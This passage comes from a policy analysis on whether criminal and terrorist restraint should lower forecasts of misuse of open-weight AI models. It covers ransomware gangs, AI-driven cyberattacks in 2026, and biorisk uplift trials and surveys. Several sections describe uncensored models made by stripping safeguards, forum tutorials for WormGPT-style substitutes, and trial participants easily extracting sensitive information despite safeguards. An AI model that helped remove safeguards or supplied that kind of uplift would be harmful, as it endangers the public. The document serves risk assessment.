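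The quarrel over the ransom shows another weakness in gang rules. No court will enforce a deal between a gang and its affiliates, just as none would in Reuter's illegal markets. A gang willing to cheat its most successful affiliate and disappear does not need a good reputation, so it has no reason to follow a rule meant to protect one.

### An apology from a nursery's attackers

The clearest recent reversal came from Radiant, a new group with hardly any reputation to lose. In September 2025 it stole records on about 8,000 children from Kido, a chain of nurseries, and published photographs and personal details of some of them to make the company pay. The public was furious, and within about a week the group blurred the photographs, then removed everything, told the BBC it was sorry and claimed to have deleted the data. In October the police arrested two 17-year-olds in connection with the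 attack.

Like LockBit, the group set a limit only after it had crossed it. Public anger made it give up its means of pressure, a bigger concession than LockBit's. But nobody outside the group could check that it had deleted the data, and anyone could have copied the pages before it took them down.

### Have criminals held back from AI?

The rules on hospitals concern whom to attack, so they don't show whether criminals would refuse a powerful new tool. AI has been available to criminals since late 2022, and some were slow to take it up. In *Cybercriminals Can't Agree on GPTs* (2023), the security company Sophos looked at four criminal forums and found about 100 posts on AI across two of them, compared with about 1,000 on cryptocurrency over the same period. Forum users were sceptical of members who showed off malware they had written with AI.

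Most of this reluctance came from criminals' doubts that the tools worked, and such doubts disappear when the tools improve. Sophos also found long posts about AI's possible harm to society and the ethics of using it. These come closer to an objection on principle, but the people who wrote them may still have used AI, and Sophos did not check whether they did.

By 2025 the forums were hosting tutorials. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) studied "uncensored" language models, which answer harmful requests because their makers left out the usual safeguards or somebody removed them. Testing every model on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, would have taken too long, so the researchers recorded how 17,104 models were related, for instance when someone had built one by retraining another on harmful material. Starting from 1,218 models known to be uncensored,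 they used these links to infer which others were. They identified 11,598, and all 84 randomly chosen for checking were uncensored.

That number by itself is weak evidence about crime, because the researchers' definition includes ordinary models that never had safeguards. One of these was downloaded 19 million times, presumably mostly by people with no criminal purpose. Their evidence from three underground forums is smaller but more relevant. They found 32 listings related to uncensored models, chiefly for erotic role-play, writing malicious code and hacking. Experienced users guided newcomers and shared scripts and instructions for building cheap substitutes for WormGPT and FraudGPT, two AI services that criminals had sold.

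Thirty-two listings are not many, and researchers see only the parts of forums they can get into. Still, people who objected to the technology would be unlikely to teach strangers to use it. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, mentions another sign of demand, a model called Xanthorox that its makers designed for hacking and released on darknet forums in early 2025.

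There is no well-documented case of a criminal forum banning AI tools because of the harm they might do, though one could exist on a forum that researchers have not examined. The 2021 ransomware ban shows what would probably prompt such a ban. XSS acted when ransomware endangered the forum itself, after a crisis that people could trace to a particular gang and that embarrassed the Russian government. AI assistance is usually harder to trace, because an attack planned with a model can look much like one planned without it. If forums did ban AI tools, sellers could move elsewhere, as they did in 2021, and anyone who already had a model could keep using it.

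By early 2026, criminal groups and state-linked attackers were actively using general-purpose AI in their operations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report left open whether attackers or defenders would gain more from the technology.

### The autumn of 2026

On 3 November 2026 Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents. By then AI was already helping to uncover far more software weaknesses, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks exploiting them, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). On 24 November the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

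The attackers were using what the NCSC calls agentic offensive frameworks, programs that let an AI model work through the steps of a break-in largely by itself. Their makers meant them for companies that test their own defences. The NCSC attributed the low cost of the attacks to the wide availability of such frameworks, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell illicit access to commercial models (*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* quotes the agency's post; Martin, 2026). Open models had become good enough for this work. Britain's AI Security Institute found that the best open model it tested in 2026 was four to seven months behind the leading closed models on hacking tasks.

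The NCSC did not estimate how many of the attackers used open models and how many used stolen or resold access. This matters because a company can cut off a customer who abuses its service, but not someone who has downloaded an open model. The agency also said that none of the weaknesses were new, and that the tools gave attackers no ability a typical criminal would have lacked. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough, but also noisy and therefore fairly easy for defenders to spot. Part of the recorded rise may therefore reflect easier detection, although the agency reported incidents across several sectors and did not dismiss the rise.

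The most common framework was ARTEX, an open-source program released in July. The FBI said both criminals and state-backed groups were using it. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Hacker News, notes that ARTEX disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October. A count of ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November found 8,427, of which 7,596 first appeared after 8 October. Some belonged to researchers and professional testers, so this is not a count of criminals, but it shows that the program kept spreading after it left GitHub.

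On 5 December the FBI widened its warning from ARTEX to AI-assisted attacks in general. It said that campaigns since at least October had targeted organisations around the world in several critical sectors, including government and law enforcement. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that ARTEX's users had also targeted health care and energy. The FBI named no victims or culprits and gave no number of incidents. CISA, which helps American organisations recover from cyberattacks, said that week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

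Neither agency said how many of these attackers were ransomware affiliates, or whether any gang had changed its rules because of AI. But the targets included hospitals, power companies and the police, so the attacks show no sign of restraint. Even if some criminals refused to use the new tools, enough others used them for two governments to notice within a few months.

In its 2026 annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat*, the NCSC judged that AI was unlikely to change hostile actors' goals fundamentally but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, concluded from its own study of misuse in 2026 that high-risk attackers now differ from low-risk ones in how well they coordinate the AI's work, and no longer in technical skill.

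People still chose the targets and supervised the attacks that the FBI described, so a gang that wanted to spare hospitals could still tell its affiliates to do so. But the rule would apply only to people who rent that gang's software. An attacker with a free framework and a downloaded model can break in and steal data without any gang's software, so no gang can withhold his share of the ransom or expel him for attacking a hospital.

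## What the record implies for forecasts of misuse of open AI models

Lone attackers also escape most of the pressures that have restrained armed groups and criminals, so forecasts of AI misuse have to allow for them as well as for organised groups. Forecasters focus mostly on what an AI model can do, because they can measure that, and much less on who would want to use it for harm.

### Tests, trials and surveys

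The quickest way to judge a model is to test it directly. One such test, the Virology Capabilities Test, has 322 questions written by virologists with doctorates about practical laboratory problems, according to James Zhang's master's project at Tsinghua University, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading AI model of early 2025 outscored 94% of expert virologists on the test.

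Capability tests are cheap and easy to repeat, but they test the model alone, without anyone having to act on its answers. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told a committee of the Canadian parliament in February 2026 that the tests can show a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

Uplift trials measure what people can do with a model. Zhang, Knight and colleagues recruited 57 novices, people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments, and gave them problems relevant to biosecurity. They worked either with several leading AI models or with only the internet, for up to 13 hours on the longest problems. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts working without AI also attempted four of the eight problem sets, and the novices with AI beat them on three. Almost 90%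 of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information out of the models, despite the safeguards.

This is strong evidence about answering questions and weaker evidence about anything else. Ten people did all the written and multiple-choice tasks, and participants knew whether they had AI. No one did laboratory work. However, the AI models often scored higher alone than the novices using them, so more practised users might have gained more.

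Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory for eight weeks, with or without AI, on tasks that stand in for the work of rebuilding a virus. Of those with AI, 5.2% finished the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference that chance could easily produce. A pooled analysis of all the tasks estimated that participants did about 1.4 times as well with AI, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI hindered them, to 2.62. People with AI tended to get further before they got stuck. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

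The two trials are consistent. AI helped novices a great deal with written problems but only a little, if at all, with laboratory work. The first result therefore doesn't show a fourfold rise in the number of people who could make a biological weapon. But only nine people finished the core tasks in the laboratory trial, too few to rule out a doubling. Both trials also used models from mid-2025, which are far behind those of late 2026.

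*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. The median expert estimated a 0.3% yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most of those surveyed did not expect AI to do this before 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

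Taken literally, the experts' answers meant that the risk had already risen fivefold. However, Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that when the institute later surveyed 77 forecasters about the laboratory trial, their median estimate of the yearly risk was still 0.3%. Few of them seem to have made the adjustment that the earlier experts had said they would make. These forecasters also expected 27% of the novices with AI to finish the core tasks, about five times the true figure. After learning the result, they lowered their median risk estimate to 0.2%.

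AI passed the exams much sooner than forecasters expected, but it then helped people in the laboratory much less than they had predicted. Raising their estimate to 1.5% because of a test score was probably too large a change, at least for the models of 2025.

### Where motives come in

Capability tests involve no attackers, and everyone in an uplift trial is there to complete the task. At most, these methods estimate how many people *could* do harm. AI developers seldom address whether those people would hold back.

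James Zhang collected the descriptions of attackers in twelve leading AI developers' safety policies as of April 2026. Most describe the attackers' skill or resources. Amazon's policy refers to "a non-subject matter expert", Google DeepMind's to "low to medium resourced actors", and Microsoft's to people with doctorates or science degrees. The start-up Magic is unusually specific and describes a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million. Some policies use only a label such as "terrorists". Cohere, Naver and Nvidia don't describe attackers, and major developers of open models such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have published little on the subject.

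The policies use words such as "malicious" and "determined", which imply a motive but don't indicate how common it is. Anthropic's reference to actors "not bound by a credible governance regime" is perhaps the closest any policy comes to discussing restraint, but it concerns outside control more than an actor's own reasons for holding back.

James Zhang proposes to describe attackers more precisely by rating six capacities: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment and other infrastructure, money, and time. His two sample profiles, a radicalised graduate researcher and a small gang that wants money, mention motives, but the motive doesn't affect the rating.

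Leaving motives out makes sense when designing a test. A developer can test whether a model would help a radicalised biologist by running the trial with an ordinary one. But the test doesn't measure whether anyone would attempt an attack, so it is misleading to read it as a forecast. The scheme also treats a large organisation only as an advantage to the attacker, although its leaders may forbid an attack.

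Survey forecasts do take motives into account, but they combine them with other factors. Parry and colleagues counted accidental releases from laboratories as "human-caused", and restraint among terrorists would not prevent those. Their respondents thought that if AI made novices five times as likely to finish the laboratory tasks, the risk of an outbreak would only roughly double, from 0.3% to 0.7%. They evidently believed that something besides laboratory skill limits such events. Part of the reason may be that few people have a motive, but nobody asked the respondents to separate the causes.

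### A forecast with motive in it

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, estimates the risk that an individual, or a group of up to five people acting for no organisation, will cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. It multiplies the number of people with suitable education and money by the share who could make a virus, the share who would get past practical obstacles such as the police, the share who would try in a given year, and the chance that the disease would spread. The share who would try, which Righetti calls the "radicalization rate", is the report's separate estimate of motive.

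The report then compares today's risk with a future in which AI enables an extra 10% of people with a science or engineering degree to make an influenza virus, and also helps them plan an attack:

| Righetti's central estimates | Baseline | With such an AI |
|---|---|---|
| People able to do it | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Attempts per million able people a year: biology doctorates | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Attempts per million able people a year: other science or engineering degrees | 0.03 | 0.06 |
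| Attempts per million able people a year: everyone else | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Chance that an attack starts an epidemic | 20% | 20% |
| Yearly chance of such an epidemic | 0.15% | about 1% |

The number of able people grows elevenfold, but the risk grows only about sevenfold, mainly because the newly able are less likely to try. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave slightly lower figures, with the risk rising from 0.1% to 0.6% a year. This work is not fully independent support for the survey's findings, because Righetti helped to run the survey and used its answers. The laboratory trial found nothing close to a 10-point gain, so the models of 2025 did not bring about the scenario in the right-hand column.

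The radicalisation rate is the least certain number in the table. Past cases suggested about 0.01 attempts per million people a year, and a comparison with other rare kinds of violence suggested 0.1. Some surveyed experts gave answers as high as 100, which Righetti thought unreasonable. Righetti's plausible range for each of the first two groups runs from a tenth of the central estimate to ten times it. Someone who believes in restraint could halve the rate, and therefore the final risk, but that change is small compared with the existing uncertainty.

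It may also be wrong to lower the rate for restraint at all. A forecast based on how often people have attempted something already leaves out those who considered it and held back, so lowering it would count their restraint twice. A discount makes sense only if the forecaster started from capability, for example by assuming that everyone who could attack would.

Records of past attempts are incomplete too. Righetti found about eight public cases involving the toxin ricin in the United States this century, or roughly one every three years. Some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year probably intend to use it. If they are right, the public record understates intent about thirtyfold, and correcting for that would raise a forecast far more than any plausible allowance for restraint would lower it.

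### Reasons to lower the forecast

People who expect restraint can point to Iraq in 1991, al-Nusra and the ransomware gangs that leave Russia alone. All of them had something to lose and knew who could take it away.

A contagious disease should worry such groups even more than gas, because it could spread to their own members and supporters. Righetti notes that al-Qaeda and the Islamic State directed their scientists towards weapons that do not spread between people. Most terrorists also have easier ways to get the attention or political result they want.

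Cost may help to keep the most capable open models in the hands of organisations. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that running and retraining the largest ones takes so much computing power and expertise that the risk of misuse lies mainly with well-resourced actors. If so, those best able to misuse these models would often have leaders, property and territory to protect.

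This last argument is weaker than it looks. Tse and colleagues themselves warn that one person can strip the safeguards from an open model and pass the altered version to many others. Small models also improve, and people can rent computers. One of the two organisations behind the framework, the Chinese company Z.AI, develops large open models, so it has an interest in the conclusion that few people can misuse them. And wealth does not guarantee caution, since Aum Shinrikyo had about $1 billion.

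### Why the past may mislead

The strongest objection is that most of the new users would belong to no group. Righetti adds that people who act alone may be more willing to kill indiscriminately, because they regard fewer people as their own. Righetti's estimate defines an attacker as at most five people with no organisation behind them, which excludes nearly all the actors whose restraint the historical record describes.

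The rarity of past attacks may also have had little to do with restraint. According to Righetti, the most common explanation for the absence of epidemic terrorism is that it is technically difficult and, partly for that reason, rarely attempted. Abandoned plots fit this explanation, since many of the plotters turned to bombs instead. AI may reduce the difficulty without changing anyone's scruples. It could raise the number who try as well as the number who succeed, because someone who expects a one-in-five chance of success after three months is more likely to begin than someone who expects a one-in-a-hundred chance after a year.

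Righetti assumes that the number of would-be attackers still at work halves each time the effort doubles, so only about 8% of those who put in a month would last a year. On this assumption, a year's work has been a fairly good barrier because most people give up first. An AI model that cut the work to a few months would let many of them finish.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) similarly warns against taking the absence so far of widespread catastrophic misuse of open models as evidence of safety, since the models are improving quickly. The warning is sound, but the rarity of even crude chemical attacks is still some evidence that few capable people want to use such weapons.

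Copies of an open model also remain available after a group stops holding back. Escobar's pause lasted about a year, and BlackCat dropped its rule against attacking hospitals within days of a police operation. Anyone who relies on a group's restraint when releasing a model has to rely on it for as long as copies exist, including under the group's future leaders.

### An invented example

The following arithmetic uses invented numbers to illustrate how much difference restraint can make. Its rate for individuals is hundreds of times higher than any of Righetti's central estimates.

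Suppose 100 groups could carry out some kind of attack, and each has a 1% chance of trying in a given year. On average, they would make one attempt a year. If 10,000 individuals could also do it, each with a 0.01% chance of trying, they would add another attempt a year on average, for a total of two.

If restraint stops 90% of the group attempts, the total falls from 2 a year to 1.1, a cut of 45%. If open models then make ten times as many individuals capable, and the newcomers are as likely to try as the others, individuals make ten attempts a year and the total rises to 10.1.

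| Invented case | Attempts by groups | Attempts by individuals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restraint | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Restraint stops 90% of group attempts | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| No restraint, ten times as many capable individuals | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Restraint, ten times as many capable individuals | 0.1 | 10 | 10.1 |

The groups are equally restrained in the second and last rows, but in the last row their restraint removes only 8% of all attempts. To bring the total back to two, the groups would also have to stop about four in five of the attempts by individuals. That would mean policing strangers, which gangs have rarely managed even against people they could find, such as fentanyl cooks.

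The result assumes that the newcomers are as dangerous as the people who were already capable, and that the number of capable people grows tenfold. An optimist could fairly dispute both assumptions. Righetti's baseline gives able people with ordinary science degrees a tenth of the rate for biology doctorates. If the 90,000 newcomers were also a tenth as likely to try, they would add 0.9 attempts instead of 9, and the total would be about 2, the same as at the start. The tenfold growth is less controversial, since it is close to the elevenfold growth in Righetti's scenario.

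The other assumption is that all attempts do equal harm. If a group's attack did 50 times as much harm as an individual's, restraint would cut the expected harm by 75% even after the number of capable individuals had grown tenfold. Restraint therefore lowers a forecast of deaths much more than a forecast of incidents. But a group can do more harm partly because it has specialists and can divide the work, and a capable AI model could give one person some of those advantages.

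### Fraud and hacking

Fraud and hacking need a separate forecast. Many people commit these crimes every day, and a single fraud is rarely shocking enough to provoke a crackdown on other criminals. The rules that ransomware gangs have adopted are about whom to attack, and criminals already use AI for hacking. Restraint may still change who is harmed. A forecaster would be right to expect fewer ransomware attacks on Russian hospitals than on American ones, but has little reason to expect fewer attacks overall.

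Forecasters also have much better data on hacking than on biological attacks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that experts on cyberattacks can draw on decades of incident records, while the number of attempted sophisticated biological attacks in modern times is effectively zero. To estimate the biological risk, researchers have combined structured rounds of expert judgement with computer simulations and AI systems that imitate experts. These methods can show how much experts disagree, but they can't supply data on real attacks.

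The records on fraud are thinner than those on hacking. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe AI-assisted scams, fraud and blackmail as well documented, but say that systematic data on how common and serious they are is still limited. Even so, people would soon notice a bad forecast of ordinary cybercrime, whereas a bad forecast of epidemic terrorism could go uncorrected for decades, or until the first attack. For example, a forecast that missed the rise in AI-assisted attacks would have been proved wrong when British officials noticed the rise in autumn 2026.

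Some forecasts don't separate deliberate attacks from other AI disasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would drive an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. A huge cyberattack that killed nobody would count, and so might an accident with no attacker. The result is worrying, but discounting the whole figure for restraint would be a mistake, because much of the risk may not depend on anyone's decision to attack.

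Hacking that could kill many people, such as an attack on a power grid in winter, falls between the two. Governments and large gangs might avoid it for fear of retaliation, as they avoid some other weapons, while a lone attacker might not understand what the computers control.

### What releasing the weights adds

Debates about open models usually concern marginal risk, or how much a particular release adds to the harm people could already do. In August 2025, before releasing its open model gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tested it on the practical knowledge that biological work requires. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model, according to James Zhang, and open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. The company's researchers concluded that the release could add some new biological capability. But the marginal risk of one more model is small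 when similar models are already available.

This reasoning is correct for a single release but can mislead over many. Each developer can say that its model adds only a little compared with the last open one, while these small additions accumulate. James Zhang makes a related complaint that developers who imagine different attackers measure their additions from different starting points.

Restraint also reduces marginal risk, the risk that a release adds, less than it reduces total risk. States and large armed groups can often hire specialists, so they can already learn much of what a model could teach them. A release helps most those who had no such help before, and few of them are accountable to anyone. Even if most dangerous organisations hold back, that is therefore little reason to think a particular release is safe.

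Open models also have benefits to weigh against the risk of misuse. Outsiders can inspect them for flaws, and researchers can do safety work that needs access to the parameters. Hospitals and firms can keep sensitive data on their own machines. Tse and colleagues add that defenders can use open models to find and fix weaknesses without depending on a few companies. They still conclude that because developers of open models cannot correct a mistake after release, they should adopt safety measures at lower levels of capability than developers of closed models.

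The experts in the 2025 survey thought precautions could remove most of the added biological risk. They put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if the leading models had to stay closed, with safeguards against users who try to trick them, and if companies that make DNA to order had to screen customers and orders. The experts judged these measures together, so their answers don't show how much of the reduction depends on closed weights. Screening DNA orders would also work against someone with an open model.

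Keeping a model closed mostly delays wide access to its capabilities. Open models lagged the best closed ones by an average of three months on Epoch AI's index of general capability in October 2025, and by four months in the first part of 2026. The lag is longer in hacking. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months, and Britain's AI Security Institute found a similar range. These figures do not cover biology, where the lag could be different.

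The few months that open models take to match closed ones are enough time to patch software or tighten screening, but not to wait for studies that take longer. Hong and colleagues ran their laboratory trial in the summer of 2025 and published it in February 2026, by which time the best open models had probably caught up in general ability with the closed models in the trial. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons. Those safeguards cover the companies' own services, but not an open model that reaches the same ability a few months later.

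If the gap between closed and open models holds, forecasters can treat the hacking that testers can do with the best closed models in December 2026 as a reasonable guide to what anyone with enough computing power will be able to do with an open model by the summer of 2027.
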